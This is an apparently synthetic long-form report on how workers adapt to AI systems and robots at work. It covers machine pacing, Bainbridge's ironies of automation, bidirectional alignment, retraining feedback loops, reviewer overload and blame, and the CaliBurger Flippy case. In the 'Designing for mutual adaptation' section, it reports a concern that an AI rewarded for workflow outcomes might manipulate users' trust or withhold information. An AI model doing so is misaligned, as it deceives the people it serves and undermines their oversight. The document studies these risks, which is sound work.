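# When Workers Adapt to AI Systems: Pace, Judgement and Oversight at Work

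## What it means for workers to adapt to an AI system

Workers adapt to an AI system or robot when they make a lasting change in how they work so that it can do its part. In March 2018, for example, a CaliBurger restaurant in Pasadena, California, switched off its burger-flipping robot after one day, and the chain's owner decided to retrain the staff around the machine's timing, according to Arkansas Online's *Burger-flipping robot decommissioned*. Workers in banks and hospitals adapt too, and doing so is often sensible. It becomes a safety question when the same workers must also catch the system's mistakes, because the habits that keep the system running smoothly may also let its errors through.

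A change must last to count as adaptation, so temporary compliance does not qualify. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management in the United States about the AI systems they use. One of them, a crew member at a multinational chain with automated scheduling, described colleagues who followed the system for a while after a visitor nagged them about it, then drifted back to their own arrangements. This would have been adaptation if the crew had kept following the system.

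Adaptation takes four main forms. Workers match a machine's pace, as the Pasadena cooks did when they had to learn to "work around his schedule", according to a company executive quoted by Digital Trends. Workers also tailor what they enter to a system's quirks. In the banks that Lee and colleagues studied, automated underwriting software approves or denies loans, and bankers tell customers the decision. One banker wanted to know, of a denied application, "how can I adjust it to fit that category?" Such adjustments may improve the customer's finances or only the way the application describes them.

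A third form is deferring to the system's judgement. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the AI recommendation had become the team's starting point, so that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Finally, people rearrange the workplace to suit the system, which can mean moving shelves or staff. At one chain, the scheduling software took over so much of the manager's role that a person came in only once a week, to check that the crew was following it. These forms often overlap. For example, a banker who searches for the right category has usually already accepted that the software's decision will stand.

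### Alignment, and with whom

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what the people it serves or affects want. Researchers mostly treat a poor fit as a fault in the system, which its developers should fix through training or engineering. Some hold that alignment also includes people's adjustment to AI, a view called bidirectional alignment.

The people a system serves or affects seldom all want the same thing. At the loan desk, for example, the vendor that sells the underwriting software wants banks to keep buying it. The bank wants loans decided quickly and in volume, and a branch manager whom Lee and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that the software achieves this. The customer wants the loan or, if refused, a reason, which the banker has to give without having access to it. Managers and staff also differ. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignore the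 system's output spoil the plan for everybody else, while lower-level workers tended to see only their own assignments and could not inspect the reasons for them. Somebody also set a target for the software, and that target may not exactly match what any of these people want.

So a claim that a workplace system is "well aligned" is incomplete until one specifies with whom. The claim can also become true without any change to the system, if staff change their habits until the friction stops.

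### Machine pacing and the coal face

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor thought that the conflict of aims was largely a mistake. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) wrote that "in the future the system must be first", meaning a system of management, not a machine. He held that employers and employees had the same true interests, and that high wages and low labour costs would arrive together once everyone worked by scientific method at their best speed. His chief obstacle was "soldiering", or deliberate slow working. Taylor conceded that most of it came from workers' careful study of their own best interests, which is hard to reconcile with the harmony he promised. He replied that bad management had made slowness rational and that good management would remove the reason for it.

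Machine pacing means that equipment or software, not the worker, sets the speed of work. *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork* (Hurrell and Colligan, 1987), a review by two researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, sorts jobs by whether the worker or the machine starts each task and which of them controls how long it lasts. A job is fully machine-paced when the machine does both. The worker's output then depends heavily on tolerance time, the period for which each item stays within reach. Experiments in the 1950s found that people on a paced line may produce as much as people working freely if the tolerance is generous, but that they miss items if it is tight. The likely reason is that people working at their own pace take longer over a few items than over the rest, and a tight tolerance doesn't allow the extra time. In checking work, those items are presumably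 the hard cases.

The evidence on how pacing affects health is mixed. Hurrell and Colligan highlighted a study of a British car plant because it separated pacing from repetition. It linked pacing to anxiety but not to dissatisfaction, while the reverse was true of repetition. Results on heart rate, blood pressure and job satisfaction conflicted. They concluded that the effects of pacing are not always negative but "seldom positive". The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Pacing* (2011) cites a 1976 study in which 45% of industrial workers preferred machine-paced work, 45% preferred to set their own pace, and the remaining 10% disliked work of any type. The same article advises employers to let people set their own pace in tasks with a heavy mental or perceptual load.

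*Stress/strain and linespeed in paced work*, a 1981 study of US government poultry inspectors, used questionnaires from 418 people who examined carcasses at a rigidly controlled line speed, usually 15 to 23 a minute. Inspectors whose line speed was close to the speed they preferred reported the least tension, boredom and low mood. The study concluded that machine pacing "definitely causes" strain, but a questionnaire cannot establish this, since unhappy inspectors might also report a wider gap between their actual and preferred speeds. The questionnaires also did not measure how many diseased birds the inspectors missed.

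The classic evidence on whether a machine dictates how people work around it comes from British coal mines. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, studied what happened when mechanisation replaced small, self-directed crews with long coal faces worked in a three-shift cycle. As The Lean Thinker's *What is a "Socio-Technical System?"* (2022) summarises the paper, the schedule was rigid but coal seams are not uniform, so each shift inherited obstacles from men it no longer saw, and goodwill declined. On a visit to his old colliery, Bamforth, a former miner, found a new seam where the men, with union support, had proposed their own staffing and worked in largely self-governing groups. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled this as the origin of the idea that an organisation should seek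 the best match between its technology and its work groups rather than design the groups to suit the technology.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, later compared two coal faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men rotated through the tasks and shared a single pay packet. Men on the divided face missed 20.0% of possible shifts, compared with 8.2% on the shared one. Output reached 67% of estimated potential on the divided face and 95% on the shared one, before any allowance for the divided face's poorer haulage. About a quarter of working time on the divided face went on extra work that one group had made for another. Two faces are a small sample, and because they differed in both pay and organisation, nobody can say which mattered more. But the comparison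 does show that a given machine permits more than one way of working.

### Ordinary learning and contested change

Everyone who takes up a tool adapts to it, and no one objects that drivers have to learn the clutch. The contested cases differ in who chose the change, who bears its burdens, and whether the worker can refuse it. The miners on the new seam adapted thoroughly to machinery, but they had proposed the arrangements themselves and shared in the results. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed did not make the lending decisions, had few means of changing them, and faced unhappy customers in person. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this situation, in which the worker still answers for an outcome that the system now determines.

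The answers to these questions show where to look for harms that the person who made the decision would not experience. They do not settle whether a change is harmful, because an employer may impose a system that makes the work lighter and safer, and a worker may gladly choose one that lets a hard-won skill decay.

### What oversight needs

Oversight is a person's real ability to notice, question and stop a system's errors, and signing an approval form does not amount to it. It requires time, information, skill, and the authority to disagree without penalty. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the best account of why time, information and skill run short. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits. The central irony is that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as possible,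 yet still rely on those operators to do the tasks that could not be automated and to monitor the ones that were.

The most obvious problem for someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system is lack of time. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called on suddenly has to act on minimal information. People also cannot check each step of a computer's work when it weighs more factors than they can, and faster, so the human monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge observed that even this is impossible if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough.

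An overseer has to know what correct behaviour would look like and be able to trace how the system reached its answer. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that it would help if the software gave a warning when the quality of a scan, or a mismatch between the scan and the software's training data, made its reading less reliable.

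Both manual skills and mental ones, such as diagnosing a fault, fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later generations could not be expected to have. A physician in Lee and colleagues' study faced a similar problem in training. The decision-support tools were too opaque to learn from, so the physician developed independent judgement by other means before learning to use them.

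Lee and colleagues add most to Bainbridge on the question of authority. The radiologists they interviewed made the final call, and overruling the software was a normal part of the job. The recruiting director could also overrule it, but had to explain the choice to the team, whereas agreeing required no explanation. Asking for reasons is not wrong in itself, but asking only when someone disagrees makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Some bankers had even less discretion. They knew of bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but the software gave them little means of entering that information. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on platform work, addresses part of this problem. As National Law Review quotes it, overseers must have "the competence, training, and authority necessary to exercise that function", but the phrase does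 not mention time.

An override is a person's decision to reject or change what a system recommends. Few overrides may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking its output. Two tendencies can lead people to stop checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Habituation is a decline in attention after many similar, mostly harmless requests. Bainbridge used neither term but described similar problems. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has behaved well for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

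People do not always defer more to a system when their workload is heavier. Bainbridge also cited a 1972 report in which people left most of the responsibility to the computer when their workload was light and overrode the computer much more often when their workload was heavy.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain how people might come to serve a system's needs instead of their own, and what we would expect to observe if they had. It cannot establish how often this happens. News reports and company records show what a particular kitchen, warehouse or insurer did, sometimes in the company's own words, but reporters and companies choose which cases become public. Injury statistics cover many sites over several years. However, warehouses with robots may differ from those without them in size or in the goods they handle, and an injury count does not show whether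 anyone's judgement has changed.

Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, but they are often short and artificial. Hurrell and Colligan found that laboratory studies of pacing gave a clearer picture of performance than field studies but were short and in many ways unrealistic. The field studies relied on workers' own reports and did not control for age, pay, shift patterns and many other factors. Experiments with AI have the same limits as the laboratory studies, and a lasting change is hard to detect in an experiment that takes an afternoon.

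Software teams keep unusually full records of code review, because their tools log who approved each pull request (a code change submitted for checking before it is added to the main code) and what comments they wrote. The records do not show how much of the code a reviewer read, so someone who approved a change without comments may have studied every line or none.

Interviews can uncover reasons and pressures that logs don't record, but 16 people are too few to show how common an experience is. Surveys can show that, though their questions are coarser. Technology has added tasks for more than 40% of workers, according to Social Europe's *Four Decades of Data Reveal a European Workforce Transformed Beyond Recognition* (2026), which reports on the 2024 working conditions survey by the EU agency Eurofound. That figure does not show whether the new tasks support the worker or the technology.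 Trials can show that a change in design or procedure helped in the setting where it was tested. Laws set out what employers owe the people who oversee these systems, but checking whether employers provide it requires inspections or on-site research.

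## Theory: who is aligned to whom, and how pressure could weaken oversight

Four serious schools of thought differ on how to describe the Pasadena restaurant's decision to retrain its cooks around a robot's timing. The restaurant was completing the robot's alignment, making the adjustments a new machine normally requires, demoting the cooks, or using new equipment to pursue its own targets. The four schools largely agree on the facts, but they disagree about whose aims count and whether workers who have adapted to a system are better or worse at checking it.

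### Human adaptation as half of alignment

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers, most of them from 2019 to early 2024, and found that researchers often treat alignment as static and one-way. They describe it as bidirectional. One half is the familiar work of building human specifications into an AI system through training, steering and customisation. The other half, which they call aligning humans to AI, concerns how people change their thinking and behaviour, and aims to help them understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to AI.

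This second half is easier to defend than its name suggests. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes "criteria drift", in which users' standards change as they see what a model produces, so a system that fits their earlier standards may soon no longer suit them. Adaptation can also improve oversight. A radiologist who has learned which scans the software misreads should catch more of its errors. Shen and colleagues want people to be able to identify and stop risky AI behaviour during use, which takes experience with the system. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a later workshop proposal by Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), also emphasises people who "critically engage with and evolve alongside AI systems".

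The definition does not settle what should happen when critique and adaptation conflict. A reviewer who learns to work smoothly with a system has adapted to it, and so has one who learns to distrust it and sends half its output back. But a manager who measures friction will call only the first reviewer aligned. Shen and colleagues reject a single answer to whom AI should align with, and favour combining the views of the groups that a system affects. At the loan desk, this would give the customer and the banker a say alongside the bank.

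Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, applied the bidirectional view to an AI agent that organises university seminars by emailing speakers and filling slots. Ten people used it in a two-day laboratory simulation, and they became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the agent more. Their reliance may have grown because they had taught the agent their preferences through edits, which it turned into rules for later use, because they no longer felt the need to check its work, or both. They still wanted control in unusual cases and where the right action depended on context.

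### Technology that pays only once work is reorganised

Economists who study complementary investment explain why a general-purpose technology, such as electric power or computing, often adds little to productivity for years after firms buy it. The gains depend on layouts, procedures and skills that the firms have yet to develop. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces this delay in American factories. Owners at first tended to add electric motors to their existing plant, with one motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. Once they gave each machine its own motor, they could arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved, in lighter, single-storey buildings. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

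On this view, an employer who changes the work but not the machine is making the investment needed to benefit from the machine. Workers can benefit too. David and Wright argued that separate motors gave individual workers more scope for specialisation and discretion, although the new layouts also sped up the flow of work. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. However, David and Wright linked the rise most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which suggests that workers in electrified factories gained partly because employers could no longer replace them so easily.

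Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, extended the argument to AI. Firms spend early on new processes and training, which national accounts measure poorly, so official figures understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. In the published version (2021), they estimated that counting such investment related to computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

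Some of the early loss is real, though. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, combined two large surveys of US manufacturers with production records. Productivity was initially 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in a plant's AI use. A method designed to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had AI skills on site. Early adopters that got through the initial loss later grew faster on average. They also shed labour in the short term, and the data do not show what happened to the individual workers.

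At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had previously worked. "Lean" production systems like these depend on workers who can handle exceptions as they arise. A plant that drops such practices to make room for AI may therefore lose some capacity for oversight as well as output, though McElheran and colleagues did not test this.

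The theory can be used to excuse almost any failing system, because a manager can always reply that the gains will come once staff have finished adapting. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives this reply some mathematical support. In its model, the gains from better AI diminish as long as a firm keeps the same division of work, then generally jump at "reorganization thresholds" where a different division becomes cheaper. But *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming delayed gains whenever early performance is weak. The employer also has to invest in the adaptation rather than leave it to the workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which an employer raises expectations without giving people time to learn the tool and so undermines the gains it wanted.

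### The worker as the machine's assistant

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, distinguishes two ways a person can work with a machine. A "centaur" is a person whom a machine assists, such as a chess player who consults an engine. A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine, doing whatever it cannot yet do, at the speed it requires. The crew that took instructions from scheduling software, with a person visiting once a week to check compliance, comes close to being a reverse centaur.

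Labour process theory, a Marxist tradition in the sociology of work, explains why employers might prefer this arrangement. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed quantity of work, and so has to find a way of getting the work done. The surest way is to take planning away from the people who do the job. Braverman drew on Taylor, who openly wanted managers to collect the knowledge that craftsmen had kept in their heads. Employers can then build the plan into a machine. Workers who only carry out the plan are cheaper, easier to replace and less able to refuse the next change.

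Braverman's account explains why people would do most of the adapting even where the software would be easy to change, a question the economists leave open. Catching a system's errors largely requires knowing how to do the job without it. If Braverman is right, employers have a reason to let that knowledge lapse, which would weaken oversight.

Later writers in the same tradition thought Braverman had made the process too uniform. Andrew Friedman argued in the 1970s that employers often do better by giving workers "responsible autonomy" than by controlling them directly, especially where the work is hard to specify. The evidence on coal and electrification supports Friedman, since in both cases new machinery was compatible with a good deal of self-direction. The radiologists who routinely overruled their software were not what Doctorow calls reverse centaurs. His term accurately describes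 one outcome of using AI at work, but that does not mean every system leads to it.

### The employer's targets

The fourth position is that workers are adapting to their employer, as they always have, and that software is how the employer's wishes now reach them. On this view, "aligning workers to AI" is the wrong description, because the software has no stake in how quickly a cook turns around. Somebody chose its target and could have chosen another. The software applies that target to every task more cheaply and consistently than a supervisor could.

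This view explains why the same technology produces such different jobs. It also predicts that, if the trouble lies in the target, a system that pursued the target more faithfully would put more pressure on the worker, and researchers who improved its alignment with its owner would make matters worse for everyone else.

The view can be tested by keeping the software and changing the target, such as by paying a warehouse team for accuracy instead of speed. If pace, overrides and habits hardly changed, the design of the machine would matter more than the employer's aims. Either way, the view is probably incomplete. The banker who looked for a category that an application would fit was adapting to a limitation of the software, and it is unclear whose target that served. Still, the view is the best starting point for asking who benefits from an adaptation, because it focuses on a decision that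 somebody could reverse. The bidirectional view is more useful for asking what a worker would have to learn to oversee the system well.

### Designing for mutual adaptation

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues proposed in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (July 2026) that developers should train AI for whole sequences of work with people. Current methods mostly reward a system for single outputs that people prefer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who trusts a coding assistant, becomes cautious after it makes mistakes, and relaxes again once it seems reliable. A system that pleases the programmer at each step could encourage too much reliance. One that admitted uncertainty or asked a question might be less welcome at that moment but lead to better code. Chen and colleagues would therefore reward the joint result over time, taking into account everything that has happened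 so far. The person and the AI count as complementary only if they do better together than either would alone.

The proposal came from a two-day workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants from 43 institutions, and it reports no trial of the method. Chen and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. A system rewarded for the results of a workflow may learn to shape users' trust and attention in ways they never agreed to, for example by withholding information. They answer that this risk makes the research more necessary. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address who decides what a good result is, and at work that will usually be the employer.

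Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, ran experiments on mutual adaptation, although no human took part in the main one. An AI agent moves through a grid of 64 squares and sees only the nine around it. Its partner, a neural network standing in for a person, sees the whole map and sends short messages. Li and Song gave the partner some human-like faults, such as garbling 5% of its messages, and programmed it to change how it communicated from time to time in response to the AI. When both sides adapted, the pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

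Li and Song also report a 46% improvement in "synergy" and a 23% improvement in robustness under unfamiliar conditions. Their synergy score, which they devised themselves, rose from 56.3 to 82.2. It combines how different the two partners are with how much better they do as a team, so the rise does not mean that the pair got 46% more done. Li and Song present the 23% improvement as evidence that mutual adaptation improved safety, but no table in the main text gives the numbers behind it. Such robustness would show that the pair kept performing, not that a person would notice the AI's mistakes.

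Another problem with the comparison is that the one-way version also lacked the learned messages, the instructor and the component that matched the partners' internal representations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the partner's adaptation. In further runs with varied settings, the best version succeeded only 15.6% of the time, which makes the 85.5% hard to interpret. The partner was also simulated, so it had no fatigue, pay or career. Li and Song acknowledge that they used no real participants and studied only short interactions, and that AI systems which actively shape human behaviour raise ethical questions. Their most useful idea for the workplace is a separate limit on how far each side may drift from its starting point, although someone must set those limits and the result depends heavily on how they are set.

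### A toy model of who moves

The following model is this report's own illustration and comes from none of the works discussed. A worker's way of working is a number h, which starts at h₀, and the system's is a number a, which starts at a₀. The starting points are a distance D apart. An employer picks the h and a that minimise

(h − a)² + k_h(h − h₀)² + k_a(a − a₀)²

The first term is the penalty for a poor fit between worker and system. The others are the penalties for changing the worker and for changing the system, weighted by the constants k_h and k_a. At the minimum, each side's movement multiplied by its own constant equals the remaining gap. That gap is therefore D ÷ (1 + 1/k_h + 1/k_a). The worker moves by the gap divided by k_h, and the system moves by the gap divided by k_a.

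If changing the system costs nine times as much as changing the worker, the worker closes 47% of the original gap and the system 5%. The worker adapts more because software is expensive to rebuild and people are flexible, not because anyone has behaved badly. In a second case, the worker's cost is the same but the employer counts only a tenth of it, perhaps because it takes the form of sore wrists or unpaid practice at home.

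| Case | Worker closes | System closes | Gap left | Total cost, counting the worker's in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (k_h = 1, k_a = 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 D² |
| System costly to change (k_h = 1, k_a = 9) | 47% | 5% | 47% | 0.47 D² |
| Same, but employer counts a tenth of worker's cost (k_h = 0.1, k_a = 9) | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.82 D² |

In the last case, the worker and the system fit each other far better than before, but the total cost has risen by 73%. The employer sees none of this increase and calculates the cost as 0.09 D², which makes the integration look very successful.

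The four positions disagree about the constants. The economists point out that k_a is high and that closing the gap is worth a great deal. Labour critics reply that employers have an interest in keeping k_h low. Those who emphasise the employer's targets would ask who chose a₀. Shen and colleagues want both sides to move, and want the people affected to have a say in how far.

The model has only one worker and one employer, with no bargaining and no option to quit. It assumes that costs rise smoothly, although an injury can happen all at once, and it ignores that a worker might enjoy learning the new way or earn more by it. The costs also stay fixed over time, although practice lowers some of them and lost skill may raise others. The most serious simplification for safety is that the model treats every difference between worker and system as waste, even though that difference allows the worker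 to notice when the system is wrong.

### Why agreement is poor evidence

Agreement between workers and a system can rise because the system has improved, because the workers have learned from it, or because they have given in. If the firm then retrains the system on the decisions of workers who have given in, their deference can come to look like an improvement in the system.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of predictions that change what they predict. Its opening example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that result from its use, so retraining would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is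 judged on the data that result from its own use. Retraining reliably reaches a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on people's behaviour.

The stable model and the optimal one can differ. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and every ten points added to the forecast make heads two points more likely. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188). The exaggerated forecast makes heads more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to make people more predictable.

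The same feedback can arise between a system and the people who check it. Suppose loan officers working alone would approve 60% of a certain class of applications, while the software's scores imply 30%. The officers give the scores four-fifths of the weight, so they approve 36%. Compared with their decisions, the software appears to be off by six points, but it is 30 points from what they would have decided without it. Developers then train the next version on these decisions, which makes its target 36%.

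What happens next depends on the officers. If they keep their own standard of 60% and go on giving it a fifth of the weight, approvals rise to 41%, then 45%, and eventually approach 60%. If they defer completely, the software stays at 30% permanently, with a perfect record. If their own standard also drifts, moving halfway towards the software's at each round, the officers and the software eventually agree on an approval rate of just under 39%, and the reasons for the original 60% are forgotten.

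Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved a general version of the hopeful case. If even a small component of the outcome does not depend on the model, suitably restrained retraining will recover the direction of that component, however strongly the model influences the rest. This is reassuring where the component is something like the real quality of a video. Workers' judgement is such a component only while it stays independent of the model, and criteria drift is a reason to doubt that it will.

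*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the first step of the loop. The researchers asked 410 online workers to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. Among workers who saw no suggestions, the majority view matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. Among those who saw them, it matched 81 to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

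These workers may have been right to accept the suggestions, since the task was subjective and had no certain answers. They did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task. But the substance of the results changed. Without suggestions, the majority found four excerpts in which someone cited data as a reason for a decision about vaccination, compared with 19 when suggestions were shown. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might hold to their own views more firmly than online workers do.

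In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) studied, partly in theory, what happens when a model learns from the decisions of people who then use it. They consider a healthcare company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses, because establishing the true ones would cost too much, and then gives the model to the same doctors. Performance may improve or decline from one version to the next, and it can settle at a good or poor level. The company cannot tell which has happened, because it measures the model only by its agreement with the doctors.

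In an encouraging experiment, Sühr and colleagues asked 1,408 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit, a puzzle with a known best answer. People advised by a poor model, whose solutions averaged 72% of the best possible value, still reached 89%, close to the 91% that people reached unaided. Those advised by the best model, which averaged 92%, reached about 93%. Sühr and colleagues estimated that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%, so a firm could start with a weak model and end up above the unaided human level. But the models had learned from correct solutions, not from earlier participants' answers, so the experiment did not test the retraining itself. Participants could also compare the value of their own solution with that of the model's, which a loan officer or a doctor can seldom do.

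To tell whether workers are making better judgements or simply deferring to the AI system, a firm needs decisions that people made before seeing the system's recommendation, or outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The rate at which workers agree with the system does not distinguish between the two.

### From pressure to lost oversight

Even a competent and conscientious person might stop catching errors. One plausible explanation is a chain of four steps, each of which implies a prediction that could prove false.

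The first link is time, and the arithmetic is simple:

time per item = reviewers × hours ÷ volume

If ten reviewers share 600 items a day and each has six hours for reviewing, they can spend six minutes on each item. If AI doubles the number of items, as it doubled reviewers' load at one software company, they have three minutes. An average of three minutes may be enough. If a tenth of the items are hard and need 20 minutes each, the reviewers can still manage by finishing the others in about a minute each. But they have to know in advance which items are hard, and an AI system's output may look equally polished whether an item is hard or easy. The link between higher volume and weaker oversight would fail if reviewers caught the same share of deliberately planted errors after their load doubled. That possibility is worth taking seriously because in the old report that Bainbridge cited, busier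 operators overrode the computer more often.

Habituation could also weaken oversight. If a system makes one serious mistake in every 200 items, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each item will see a serious mistake about every ten working hours. In between, every check turns out to have been unnecessary. As the system improves, these stretches get longer, which can weaken the reviewer's attention. Evidence against this would be that reviewers catch planted errors as reliably after months of nearly faultless output as in the first week, or that their catch rate does not depend on how rare the errors are.

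A reviewer who notices something odd must still decide whether to act on it, and that depends partly on how much effort it takes to disagree. Suppose an override takes ten minutes to write up, and catching a real error would save the reviewer an hour later. Objecting is then worth the reviewer's time only if the chance of an error is above one in six. Penalties for disagreeing with the system would raise that threshold further. Outputs that seem less suspicious go through, even though the reviewer has been careful and may not trust the system at all. This distinguishes the third link from automation bias and suggests a different remedy, which is to reduce the paperwork and penalties. If an employer removed both and reviewers still approved as many outputs they knew to be wrong, something else must have kept them from objecting.

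People can also defer too little. In Sühr and colleagues' experiment, some people submitted solutions that were worse than the model's advice even though they could see both values. A theory in which people always give in to the machine cannot explain this. A fall in overrides may therefore sometimes mean that people have stopped rejecting good advice.

The last link is the loss of unused skills, which Bainbridge described and which may eventually leave people unable to recognise a wrong answer. It also makes the earlier links worse, because a less skilled reviewer needs more time for each item and finds it harder to defend an objection. A study could test this link by comparing experienced users of a system, working without it, with similar people who never had it. If the users were just as good at the task and at spotting errors after a year or more of use, the worry would be misplaced.

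Even if all four links hold, the results need not get worse. The number of errors that get past reviewers is the number of items multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If 1,000 items have an error rate of 4% and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, eight get through. If there are instead 2,000 items with an error rate of 1% and reviewers catch only half the errors, ten get through, but the rate per item falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. An employer could reasonably accept this trade-off. It is a bad one if the remaining errors are much more harmful, or if the error rate rises again without warning when reviewers are out of practice.

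### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an error gets through, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

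One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who believed that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light on their panel showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Another of Elish's cases is the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had described this problem about 25 years earlier.

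Lee and colleagues' accountability-authority asymmetry describes a similar position in everyday work, and Elish's argument suggests why it might persist. If a firm records a missed error as the reviewer's failure, it has no reason to examine the workload, the paperwork for overrides or the reviewer's lack of training, so the next reviewer faces the same pressure. The firm can then benefit from an approval step even if it catches no errors, because the firm can blame the reviewer.

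Fear of blame might instead make people more careful. If so, reviewers who expect to be held responsible for errors should override the system more often, and those overrides should be correct. Researchers could test Elish's claim itself against disciplinary records and accident inquiries. It would be wrong if people were generally blamed according to how much control they had, with the managers who set the pace and the firms that built the system held responsible for their share of the failures.

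## Case reports and company records from kitchens, warehouses and health insurance

When CaliBurger's robot stopped work in Pasadena in March 2018, the company that owned the chain blamed the staff. This fits Elish's crumple zone, although nobody was hurt and the failure only slowed the kitchen. Employers in warehousing and health insurance have also had to choose between changing a system and changing the people around it, with more at stake. News reports, internal documents and legal proceedings contain a good deal of evidence about what they chose and why, but much less about whether workers who had adapted let more errors through.

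### The robot at the grill

Flippy, built by Miso Robotics, was a robotic arm bolted to the kitchen floor. It received orders as digital tickets, and its cameras and heat sensors tracked each patty as it cooked, according to Digital Trends. The arm flipped the patties, took them off the grill, and used different spatulas for raw and cooked meat. Workers seasoned the patties and put them on the grill, watched a screen of cooking times to know when to add cheese or prepare the buns, and finished and served the burgers.

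Accounts of what went wrong conflict. Arkansas Online reported that the robot, designed to cook 150 burgers an hour, could not keep up with the customers who came to see it. According to Restaurant Business' *Caliburger’s burger-flipping robot already a flop?*, the restaurant had too few employees to make patties for the robot and top the burgers it had cooked. Digital Trends called Flippy a victim of its own success and attributed the stoppage to workers needing more training to keep pace. All three drew on the same USA Today story and quoted the same executive, so their accounts are not independent.

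The readings may be compatible, because a kitchen line delivers burgers only as fast as its slowest station. At 150 burgers an hour, somebody has to put a patty on the grill every 24 seconds, and somebody has to finish a burger just as often. If the cooks can manage only 100 an hour, the restaurant sells 100, and a reporter could fairly write that either the robot or the staff had fallen behind the queue. None of the three accounts gives the number of orders, cooks on shift or burgers served, which a reader would need to find the slowest station.

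Cali Group officials told USA Today that the robot was not at fault. The company had a reason to prefer that explanation. Restaurant Business described it as the parent of both the restaurant chain and the robot, and noted that it had secured $10 million a month earlier to develop Flippy and other kitchen machines. To fix the problem, the company introduced protocols for preparing and seasoning patties for the robot, and began teaching them to store managers first. Hiring another cook for the preparation station might have worked as well.

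It is not known whether the retraining lasted, because the reports date from the days after the shutdown. Digital Trends, citing the Washington Post, reported that up to half the staff in the trade leave within a year, so individual cooks might not stay long enough to form new habits. Any lasting adaptation would be in the protocols that each new cook has to learn.

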